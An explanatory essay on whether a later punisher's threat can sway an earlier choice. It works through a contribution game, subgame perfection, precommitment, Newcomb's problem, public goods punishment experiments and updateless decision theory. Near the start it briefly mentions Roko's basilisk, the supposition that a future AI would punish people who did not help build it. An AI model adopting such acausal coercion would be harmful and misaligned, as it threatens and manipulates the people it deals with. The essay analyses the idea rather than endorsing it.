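# Updateless decision theory and the threat to punish non-contributors: can a later punisher influence an earlier choice?

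## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. Game theory extends this to cases where several agents choose and each has to take the others into account. Threats raise a puzzle for both. Suppose someone declines to contribute to a project, and a later agent, who would have gained from the contribution, considers punishing them for it. The punishment would come after the refusal, so it is unclear how it could have influenced it. Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off and does not undo the refusal. Yet people do give in to such threats before any punishment happens, because they expect to be punished if they refuse.

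Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent follows the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs, without first revising those beliefs in light of what it has observed. Its defenders think a punisher can have good reason to punish someone who has already refused to contribute, because that person may have predicted the punisher's policy before choosing. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI would punish people who did not help build it. The puzzle can also be stated without AI, as a game with two players and three outcomes.

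### The contribution game

An earlier chooser, A, decides whether to contribute to a project that a later agent, B, wants. If A contributes, the game ends. If A refuses, B decides whether to punish A or do nothing.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | −10 | +50 |
| A refuses, B does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A refuses, B punishes | −30 | −5 |

For example, suppose the builders of a bridge ask A, a landowner, for money. B will later run the bridge and could bar A from crossing it, but would lose some tolls by doing so. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. Punishment has to hurt A more than contributing would, or the threat would give A no reason to contribute. It also has to leave B worse off, or there would be no puzzle about why B carries it out. B cannot reward A in this game, so the threat is B's only way to influence A.

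Four moments make up the story:

1. B settles on a policy about what to do if A refuses.
2. A forms a belief about that policy.
3. A contributes or refuses. The time during which A's choice is still open is the decision window, and it closes here.
4. B acts, if A has refused.

In an ordinary threat, a blackmailer decides what he will do, the victim hears of it and chooses whether to pay, and the blackmailer then carries out the threat or doesn't. These events can also happen in a different order. The victim, A, may form a belief about the threatener, B, long before B has decided anything or even exists, and B may settle on a policy only after A's chance to act has passed.

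### Policies, equilibria and precommitment

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might observe. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it as a complete contingency plan. B has two possible policies if A refuses, which are to punish or to do nothing. Punishing lowers B's payoff by 5, but adopting the policy of punishing does so only if A refuses. If A contributes, B never has to punish.

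A moves first and may not know B's policy for certain, so A has to weigh the possibilities. The usual way is to compare the expected utility of each act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. If A thinks that B will punish a refusal with probability *p*, refusing has an expected utility of −30*p*, while contributing has a utility of −10 whatever B's policy is. Contributing is therefore better when *p* is greater than one third. For example, A refuses at a 20 percent chance of punishment, where refusing has an expected utility of −6, but contributes at 50 percent, where it is −15. So A can have reason to contribute without being nearly certain that B will punish. The difficulty is whether A has grounds for putting the chance even that high. This is the question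 of whether the threat is credible, meaning that its target has good reason to expect B to carry it out.

Game theorists approach this through the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which John Nash shared with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, described it as an outcome that no player can improve on alone when all of them have correct expectations about each other. The contribution game has two Nash equilibria if we leave aside policies that involve tossing a coin.

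In one equilibrium, A refuses to contribute and B's policy is to do nothing. A would lose 10 by switching to contributing, and B would lose 5 by switching to punishment. In the other, B's policy is to punish refusal, so A contributes and B collects 50. Refusing would lower A's payoff from −10 to −30, and B would gain nothing by dropping the policy because B never has to act on it.

Many game theorists regard this equilibrium as spurious, and a stricter test removes it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player would act in their own interest at every point the game might reach, including points it never reaches. We can find one by working backward from the last move. If A has refused, B gets −5 from punishing and 0 from doing nothing, so B does nothing. A foresees this and refuses, since contributing would give A −10 and refusing gives 0. Refusal without punishment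 is the only equilibrium left.

Selten made the case for such a test in 1965 with a game of nearly the same shape, which Slantchev (2008) works through for students in *Game Theory*. Player 1 can end the game at once, and then both players get 2. Or player 1 can pass the move to player 2, who chooses between an outcome worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and an outcome worth 0 to both. Player 2 would like to threaten to choose the second outcome, so that player 1 ends the game and player 2 gets 2 instead of 1. But once player 1 has passed the move, carrying out the threat would give player 2 0 instead of 1. A one-in-three chance that player 2 would carry it out is enough to make ending the game a reasonable choice for player 1, which is coincidentally the same threshold as in the contribution game. Slantchev concludes that player 1 should not expect player 2 to carry out the threat. Mäler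 calls a threat "empty" if carrying it out would not be in the player's interest when the time comes.

Slantchev explains that the ordinary Nash test allows empty threats because it checks whether policies are best only from the start of the game. At that point, if A is going to contribute, a policy of punishing refusal is as good for B as any other. The policy looks bad only after A refuses, which never happens in play. Selten's test also requires B's policy to be best at that later point, and much of the argument about UDT is over whether an agent should judge its options from there at all.

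B can solve this problem by precommitting, which means binding itself in advance to an act it might later prefer not to do. Suppose that before A chooses, B deposits 20 with a third party, who will return it unless A refuses to contribute and B then fails to punish A. If A refused, B would lose 20 by doing nothing but only 5 by punishing, so B would punish. If A knows about the deposit, A therefore contributes and B gets the 20 back. B ends up 50 better off than it would have been without the deposit, because it made failing to punish a worse option for itself.

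The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about threats of this difficult kind in *The Art of Commitment*. They commit a country to something it might prefer not to do, so the country has to make them persuasive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005*, credited Schelling with showing that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options". The worsening has to be overt because a deposit that A never hears of doesn't change A's beliefs.

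Someone who accepts subgame perfection can accept all of this, because the deposit changes B's payoffs and therefore changes the game. The contribution game above has no deposit. The dispute is about whether B can get the same result without one, simply by being an agent that punishes refusal and that others can recognise as such.

### Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

To recognise B as such an agent, A would have to be a predictor, someone who forms a reliable belief about what an agent will do and acts on it. Philosophers have mostly studied predictors through a thought experiment devised by the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969 and restated it in 1974 in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*.

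A Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. You may take both boxes or only box 2. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains $1 million if the Being predicted that you would take only box 2, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this when you choose, including that the Being has already made its prediction and either filled box 2 or left it empty.

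| | The Being predicted "only box 2" | The Being predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Your choice cannot cause the million to appear or vanish, since the Being has already acted. Whatever probability you give to the million being there, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, so a follower of CDT takes both.

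Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Suppose the Being is right 99 percent of the time. If you learned that you had taken only box 2, you would expect to get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 if you learned that you had taken both, most of which comes from the 1 percent of cases in which the Being is wrong. A follower of EDT therefore takes only box 2. Many of Gardner's readers calculated that, if only the expected money counts, taking one box is better as soon as the Being's accuracy passes 50.05 percent.

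Two smaller examples show what each side is worried about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who does not study because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. No follower of CDT would make this mistake, because studying makes passing more likely.

Nozick's example supports the opposite conclusion. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle life and also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would prefer to be an academic but decides to play baseball, because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since who his father was does not depend on his career. On Nozick's diagnosis, an act has to influence how things stand, not just change our estimate of how they stand.

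Is Newcomb's problem like the student's case or like the son's? Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it, 89 were for taking only box 2 and 37 were for taking both. The other writers proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Some readers said their choice depended on when the Being made its prediction. If it predicted after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the Being could pick this up. If it predicted before they had heard of the problem, they would take both, because their deliberations could not have affected the prediction.

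Critics of CDT object that people who take one box end up richer. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in advance, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Similarly, B may benefit from being disposed to punish but not from actually punishing.

The contribution game parallels Newcomb's problem. A corresponds to the Being, since A moves first based on a belief about what B will do later, and B corresponds to the person facing the boxes. For B, punishing is like leaving the $1,000 behind, because it is a small loss at the time but B would have wanted a predictor to foresee it.

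The match is imperfect in two ways. B acts knowing what A has done, while the person facing the boxes cannot see into box 2. The Being also has no money at stake, whereas A could lose 10 or 30 and can choose how to respond to what it foresees.

UDT belongs to a more recent family, the logical decision theories, which give a different answer from CDT in Newcomb's problem and do not rely on EDT's idea of good news. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, states the family's shared principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The thought is that a good predictor's forecast and your act both reflect your reasoning, so you settle both when you decide how to reason. Philosophers can call this a logical dependence, a link between two events that holds because both reflect the output of one computation,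 without either causing the other.

### Three positions on the threat

Some hold that the threat is empty, because once A has refused to contribute, punishing A can only hurt B, so B won't do it. Others, notably UDT's defenders, hold that the threat works on people who can predict what B will do, because a policy of punishing refusal can get B contributions from anyone who reliably foresees it. Still others hold that a rational target ignores the threat, because if A is known to refuse whatever B threatens, B has no reason to adopt the policy.

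## The case that the threat is empty once the choice has been made

The standard argument that the threat is empty works backward from B's move. B would do nothing after a refusal, so A can refuse without fear of punishment.

The argument assumes that the payoffs in the table cover everything B cares about. If B would enjoy hurting A, or would be ashamed to leave a refusal unpunished, then −5 is the wrong number. It also assumes that B is free to choose when the time comes, whatever it intended earlier, and that A knows all this.

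### Working backward from the refusal

If those assumptions hold, the size of the payoffs hardly matters. If the contribution were worth 50 million to B instead of 50, B would still have to choose between −5 and 0 after a refusal. If punishing lowered B's payoff by only 0.01, B would still do better by not punishing. A harsher punishment wouldn't give A more reason to contribute either, because A puts the chance of it at zero.

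The point about harsher punishment depends, though, on how sure A is that B won't punish. If A thinks there is a probability *p* of a punishment of size *H*, contributing is better when *pH* exceeds 10. For a punishment of 30 the threshold is a probability of one third, but for a punishment of 3,000 it is one in 300. So the harsher the punishment, the more certain A has to be that B will follow its own interests before A can justify not contributing.

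B can't solve this problem by announcing that it will punish. Making the announcement doesn't reduce B's payoff, and B would gain 50 if A believed it. B would therefore make the announcement whether or not it meant to punish, so A learns nothing from it. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk.

Subgame perfection rules out the equilibrium in which B always punishes refusal, and also those in which B punishes only some of the time. If B's policy is to toss a coin after a refusal and punish on heads, A expects −15 from refusing and contributes, so B never has to toss the coin. Any policy that punishes refusal with a probability above one third also gives A reason to contribute, so each is part of a Nash equilibrium. But they all fail Selten's test because, after an actual refusal, B would do better not to punish. The coin-tossing B, for example, expects −2.5 when it could have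 had 0.

B's response to a refusal matters even when A intends to contribute, partly because people make mistakes. Suppose A refuses by accident once in a hundred games, whether or not B is the type that punishes. A B that always punishes then does worse by an average of 0.05 per game than a B that never does. The ordinary Nash test does not count this loss because it assigns the refusal a probability of zero.

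Defenders of UDT object to the condition that A behaves the same way toward both Bs, because they think a good predictor would treat them differently. Game theorists who follow Selten can reply that A has already acted by the time B acts, so B is no longer choosing how A will treat it.

### Binding oneself in time and in view

Thomas Schelling and the economist Robert Strotz both wrote about precommitment in 1956, but about different problems. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* considers how precommitment can influence other people. For example, a general who burns the bridges behind his army can't retreat, so an enemy who sees them burning has reason to expect a fight.

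Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time, using the story of Ulysses as his model. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens because he knows their song will make him want to steer toward them. Strotz argued that someone who cannot bind himself in this way should choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. This is backward induction applied to one person, and by this reasoning B should not plan to punish.

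Before A chooses, B wants it to be true that it will punish a refusal, but after a refusal B would prefer not to. B could solve this problem by binding its later self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. But Ulysses's rope works even if the Sirens don't know about it, because he only needs to control himself, whereas B also needs to change what A expects.

We can see the difference by varying the deposit from the earlier example, in which B gives 20 to a third party and loses it if A refuses and B doesn't punish.

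| B's deposit | What A does | What B does | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Nothing | 0 |
| Made before A chooses, and A knows | Contributes | Gets the deposit back | +50 |
| Made before A chooses, in secret | Refuses | Punishes to save the deposit | −5 |
| Made after A has refused | Has already refused | Punishes to save the deposit | −5 |

If the deposit is secret, A refuses as before, and B then has to pay 5 to avoid losing 20. A deposit made after the refusal has the same result. In both cases B would have been better off with no deposit, so a rational B won't make one, and A has no reason to suspect one.

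If A knows that agents like B often make such deposits in secret, A might contribute in case B has made one. But A would be responding to what such agents usually do, so any particular B could skip the deposit and still receive the contribution. Unless A can check, the practice gives no individual B a reason to make the deposit.

A device can work even if backing out remains possible. The social theorist Jon Elster gives the example of a smoker who tells her friends that she is quitting, so that a relapse would also embarrass her. B's device only has to make B lose more by letting a refusal pass than the 5 B loses by punishing.

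### The argument that the past is fixed

Followers of CDT reach the same conclusion without using equilibria. When B acts, A has already refused, and nothing B does can causally affect that refusal or the belief that led to it. B should therefore hold the refusal fixed and compare the effects of punishing (−5) and not punishing (0).

The same reasoning leads followers of CDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends it by describing versions of the problem that someone could stage today. His Predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as whether they have studied philosophy, and knows how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do.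 The Predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 percent of the larger one. It is then right about 77 percent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

That is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. But leaving the $1,000 behind does not change the group's record or the contents of the box. Neal hopes that readers who see how the prediction is made will agree that taking both boxes is right. A might predict B in a similar way, for example from how often other bridge owners have punished people who refused to pay. B's decision today has no effect on what those owners did.

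B is in a weaker position than the person facing Newcomb's boxes, because B can see what A has done. Neal notes that when both boxes are transparent, advocates of EDT as well as CDT widely agree that it is rational to take both. Likewise, punishing A can't give B evidence that A contributed if B already knows that A refused. So EDT and CDT give the same answer here, although they differ when one box is sealed.

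Neal allows an exception. He argues that a Predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. If functionalism is correct, and a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. The person choosing could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice causes the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, CDT then recommends taking one box.

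Something similar could happen in the contribution game. Suppose A forecasts B's behaviour by running such a simulation, B assigns probability *q* to being the simulation when it sees a refusal, and the simulated B cares about what the real one gets. If B is the simulation, punishing leads A to contribute, which is worth 50 to the real B. If B is real, B loses 5 by punishing. Punishing is therefore better when *q* is greater than one eleventh. This is still an ordinary causal argument, and it applies only if A can run a copy of B's mind that B can't tell from itself.

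CDT also allows B to influence A's belief before A forms it. Neal stipulates that people in Newcomb's problem have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking might affect the prediction. A follower of CDT who expects to be B therefore has good reason to make a visible deposit in advance, but has no reason to punish if it failed to make one.

### Why repeated play is different

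Many real punishments look like B's but have a purpose. Suppose B will approach other landowners after A, and they will know how B has treated earlier refusals. They contribute as long as B has punished every refusal, and they all refuse once B has left one unpunished. After each round, another landowner comes along with probability *d*.

If someone refuses and B does nothing, B gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. If B punishes, it loses 5 now but can expect later contributions worth 50*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Punishing is better when *d* is greater than one eleventh. If there is an even chance of another landowner each time (*d* = 1/2), the later contributions are worth 50 on average, ten times what B loses by punishing.

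The threat now passes Selten's test, because punishing is in B's interest even after a refusal. This is consistent with the argument that the past is fixed. B can't change the refusal it is punishing, and gives up the 5 to influence people who have yet to choose.

The result depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly ten landowners. After the tenth has refused, B has nobody left to deter and won't punish. The tenth landowner therefore refuses whatever B did before, so B gains nothing by punishing the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier landowner. Game theorists have proved, in results known as folk theorems, that many outcomes can be equilibria when the end is uncertain. Some of these outcomes are bad for everyone, with players punishing each other for failing to do things that benefit nobody.

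### Whether people punish when they have nothing to gain

Economists have tested the backward-induction argument on people for more than 25 years, mostly with public goods games. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared project. Contributions benefit the whole group, but each member earns more by free riding, which means keeping their own money while benefiting from what others contribute. In some versions, players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

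The best-known design comes from Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000). They put 112 students into anonymous groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per period. Each token contributed to the group project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each student earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

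Every student played ten periods with punishment and ten without, and knew in advance when each set would end. In the periods with punishment, students saw what the others had contributed and could assign up to ten points to each of them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. If everyone cares only about money and reasons backward from the last period, nobody punishes or contributes.

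Some students stayed in the same group throughout ("partners"), while the computer reshuffled the others into new groups every period ("strangers"). Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

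Students gave 6.8 punishment points to a partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others, enough to take away about two thirds of that partner's earnings for the period. To rule out any hope of later gain from punishing, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which 48 students knew they would never meet the same person twice. These students punished low contributors as heavily as the strangers did, even in the final period.

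Elster (2005) points out that punishment might still benefit third parties, since a free rider who has lost money may cooperate more with the next group. Fehr calls this altruistic punishment. The act could therefore have a purpose for a punisher who cares about strangers, even though the punisher gains nothing.

Fudenberg and Pathak (2008), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, designed an experiment to exclude this purpose as well. They put 132 people from Boston-area universities into groups of four that changed every period. Each token spent on punishment cost the target three, the ratio Fehr and Gächter used in a second study in 2002. In some sessions, people learned after every period how much punishment they had received. In the others, they found out only after ten periods, so punishment could not change anyone's behaviour in the meantime.

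The share of people who punished in a given period was about 12 percentage points higher when punishment stayed hidden. If people punished to improve later behaviour, they should have punished less when nobody would find out in time. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that many people simply like to punish those who contribute too little.

This preference probably comes from anger. Fehr and Gächter asked people to imagine that they had contributed 16 tokens, that two others had contributed 14 and 18, and that they then ran into the fourth member, who had contributed 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their anger at 5.7 on average. The average dropped to 3.8 when the other three contributions were 3, 5 and 7 tokens.

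Defenders of the classical argument can reasonably reply that B may gain by punishing. If B is angry enough that hurting A is worth 8 to B, then punishing gives B +3 overall and doing nothing gives 0. B will therefore punish, and A can predict this by working backward in the usual way. So the experiments are evidence against the assumption that people care only about their own money, but they don't show that someone who would lose overall by punishing should do it anyway.

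### Whether expecting punishment raises contributions

The fact that people punish doesn't by itself show that others expect punishment and contribute because of it. Contributions could also rise because people lose money and learn from it. Many did learn this way in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Among the strangers, there were 368 cases in which someone was punished after contributing less than the full amount, and in 78 percent of them that person contributed more in the next period.

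But contributions also rose before anyone had been punished. In one session of strangers, students played the first ten periods without punishment, and contributions fell to about 2 tokens. When punishment became possible in period 11, contributions jumped at once, although students had to contribute before anyone could punish. In sessions with the opposite order, contributions dropped as soon as punishment was no longer possible.

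The hidden-punishment sessions support the same conclusion. People contributed between 60 and 65 percent of their tokens, with only a slight decline at the end, even though none of them knew whether they were being punished. When punishment was visible, people contributed between 35 and 45 percent. We can't safely infer from this that hidden punishment works better, because Fudenberg and Pathak ran only two sessions with visible punishment, and one of these had contributions similar to those in a hidden-punishment session held on the same day. They also ran no sessions without punishment. Still, people seem able to keep contributing for ten periods on the expectation of punishment alone.

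On the classical view, announcing a punishment adds nothing because it is cheap talk. Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013), in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, had players state, before anyone contributed, how many punishment points they would assign for each possible contribution. These threats were not binding. The 200 participants, in Rennes, played in groups of four that stayed together for 20 periods. In the main condition, each punishment point cost the punisher 1 and the target 2.

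Average contributions were 18.19 out of 20 with threats and 16.05 without, a difference that was borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The threats were exaggerated, since players who contributed at least 14 less than their group's average were threatened with an average of 8.03 points by each other member but received 3.92. Still, players who made stronger threats also punished more, so the threats carried some information.

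Masclet and colleagues also let players punish those who had not carried out their threats. Players did so, and those caught bluffing responded by threatening less. Contributions fell back to 15.95. Since the groups stayed together, players could hope to gain later from punishing now, so these results are weak evidence about a B that meets A only once.

Threats with no material penalty behind them seem to lose their effect over time. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compared fines with ratings of disapproval over 40 rounds, a length chosen to give players time to learn to ignore a punishment that took nothing from them. Disapproval did less than fines to sustain cooperation.

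The largest experiment on the subject gives a more modest estimate of what punishment achieves. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They tested 360 conditions, half with punishment and half without. The study has since appeared in *Science* (MIT Sloan, 2026).

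Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, and from 74 to 82 percent in a second wave of experiments to check the first. The rise among Fehr and Gächter's strangers was far larger, from about 19 to 58 percent. People in the newer study already contributed a lot without punishment, which left less room for an increase.

Alsobay and colleagues also scored how well groups did overall, from 0 if nobody contributes to 1 if everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant. Results varied widely between conditions, with punishment raising the score from 0.56 to 0.80 in some and lowering it from 0.78 to 0.44 in others. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect.

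In the contribution game, B loses nothing by making a threat that always works, because B never has to carry it out. Real people sometimes refuse to contribute despite the threat, and then someone has to give something up to punish them. A policy of punishing can therefore increase contributions and still leave everyone worse off.

Many people nevertheless choose to join groups that can punish. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated a 2006 experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). In each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to play in a group whose members could sanction each other. In the final round, more than 80 percent chose sanctions in six of the laboratories, and 64 percent did in Oxford.

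Contributions were much higher with sanctions in all seven places, and in five of them the results met every criterion for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, earnings were not clearly higher with sanctions. But participants could also reward each other and interacted repeatedly, so we can't attribute the whole increase in contributions to the threat of punishment.

### What the targets knew about the punishers

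The free riders in these experiments knew a good deal about the people who might punish them. These were other human beings, usually students at the same university, who had read the same instructions and could get angry for the same reasons. Fehr and Gächter asked people to imagine having contributed 2 tokens while the others contributed 14, 16 and 18. Those people expected the others' anger to be 6.3 out of 7, close to the 5.7 reported by people in the contributors' position.

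So a person who plays A against another person has some basis for estimating *p*, even without knowing this particular B. If A knows that enough people in B's position would punish, *p* can exceed one third even though B has made no deposit and there are no future rounds.

The experiments provide no such basis when B is a kind of agent that A has never met. A can't use its own feelings to predict what B would do, and has no record of similar agents to consult. A might still know B's payoffs, but working backward from them gives A no reason to expect punishment. We also can't infer from the experiments what an agent without anger would do, since anger seems to have motivated most of the punishers.

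B might still be disposed to punish. But if A has no way of finding this out, the disposition does nothing to prevent a refusal, just as a deposit made in secret would not, and B still loses 5 if A refuses.

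## The updateless case: a policy that earlier choosers can predict

Defenders of UDT have in mind cases where A can detect B's disposition to punish. If A works out B's policy before choosing, B may get contributions it otherwise wouldn't by having a policy of punishing refusal, even with no deposit and no later landowners to impress.

The computer engineer Wei Dai first described UDT in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing his own timeless decision theory (TDT) there but had not published it. Dai doubted that he would publish it soon, and built an alternative from ideas discussed on the forum.

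### The agent as a program

Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives an input X, containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y, the AI's decision. What difference does it make if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output, Z?

1. Any program that runs S on X will receive Y instead of Z. If the AI knows how such a program works, it can trace what the program would do next in each case.
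2. Some programs don't run S but run something logically tied to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same output as S. The choice between Y and Z makes a difference to these programs too.
3. Dai treats the physical world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program describes its world, so it keeps a list of candidates and has preferences about how each of them runs.
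4. S returns the output with the best expected consequences across the whole list.

Suppose that A forecasts B's behaviour by running B's algorithm. The algorithm then runs twice, once in A's forecast and once when B acts. If it outputs "punish" on the input "A has refused", then A foresees the punishment, and B loses 5 if A refuses. A CDT agent that has already seen A refuse counts only the loss.

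In Dai's four steps, the AI never revises its beliefs about which world it is in, whereas an agent would normally rule out every possibility that conflicts with what it has learned. If a program never runs S on X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way, Y and Z have the same consequences there, so the program doesn't affect the comparison anyway. But a world in which X never happens can still affect it if someone in that world predicts what S would do on X.

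An agent of this kind can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an AI must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the AI scores higher when it gives more probability to the correct colour. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. So it says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn, as it would if it had updated.

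No agent can work out all the logical consequences of its own output, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that assigns them probabilities. Dai says that how this intuition should work is an open problem. B needs such probabilities to judge how A's forecast depends on what B would do.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The clearest case in which UDT differs from both standard theories is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay, knowing that you will never meet Omega again.

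Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Nesov notes that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 for failing to pay. He rules out such a contract by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

Dai wrote the puzzle as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks for money on heads. The AI starts with $100. On heads, the program runs S and takes the $100 if S gives it up. On tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on heads and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay.

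| What S does on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

After seeing heads, a follower of CDT or EDT disregards the tails column and refuses, because refusing saves $100. A follower of UDT considers both columns and pays. Paying is the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

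B is in a similar position after A refuses. Punishing leaves B worse off in the situation it can see, and the gain comes in a situation it can't see, where A predicted the punishment and contributed.

One reader of Nesov's post suggested an everyday version. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you that has an even chance of winning $10,000. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most of us would probably pay him. But other readers pointed out that paying Bob may also encourage him to do you another favour, just as punishing one landowner may influence the next. Our intuitions about paying Bob are therefore weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

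Another reader invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is *p*, paying Omega is the better policy only when 4,950(1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000*p*, so *p* must be below about one third. Even when already facing Omega, a follower of UDT judges the policy by how likely each of them was at the start. B has to consider something similar, because some people may avoid dealing with agents known to punish. If they would have brought B enough business, a policy of punishing could lose B more than it gains from A.

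### Choosing a whole policy

In 2010 Dai found a mistake in the original theory. Suppose Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses red or green without talking to the other. They get $10 each if they choose different colours and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 asks what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses red. Red and green are both worth nothing if copy 2 would make the same choice, and both worth $10 if it would make the opposite choice, so copy 1 may as well choose red. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses red, so they get nothing.

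Dai's solution was to choose one rule covering every input before looking at the input received. Two of the four possible rules earn the money. Both copies run the same program, so they choose the same rule, such as "red for copy 1, green for copy 2", and each copy then follows it.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions of the theory exactly. In the corrected version, the expected utility of a policy *f* is

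EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible history of the world (or of all the candidate worlds, if there are several), *U*(*E*) is how good the agent considers that history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would happen if the agent followed *f*. The sum runs over all the histories. The agent computes this sum for every available policy and picks the policy with the highest total. It looks at its input only after making this choice, and then does what the policy prescribes.

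B makes only one decision in the contribution game, so both versions of UDT rank its options the same way. The correction would matter if B faced several landowners and had to coordinate its responses to them. Dai also concluded from the mistake that if logical links were not enough to get two copies of one agent to coordinate, they might not lead agents with different aims to an outcome that is good and fair for all of them.

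### Hanson's question about punishment

In September 2009, the economist Robin Hanson presented Dai and Yudkowsky with almost the same problem as the contribution game. Yudkowsky had just declared that TDT and UDT together had solved the ordinary cases in which an agent's plans conflict with its later preferences, which game theorists had long studied. In Hanson's version, A chooses whether to cheat B. As in the contribution game, B wants to be committed to punishment beforehand but is reluctant to carry it out afterwards. Yudkowsky had answered the same example in an earlier discussion by saying that an agent able to modify itself would remove the later reluctance.

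Dai replied that B is wrong to update on A's cheating as if it were a settled fact. If both players know that A can simulate B or predict it accurately, B's deciding to punish makes it more likely that A predicted punishment, and so less likely that A cheated.

Dai did not think this fully solved the problem, because A could also resolve to cheat whatever it predicted B would do. Another participant pointed out that "never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are both Nash equilibria, and only Selten's test excludes the one with punishment. Dai agreed and said that backward induction no longer seems reasonable under UDT, but it was unclear what should replace it. So UDT removes the standard objection to the equilibrium in which B's threat works, but doesn't by itself give a reason to expect that equilibrium.

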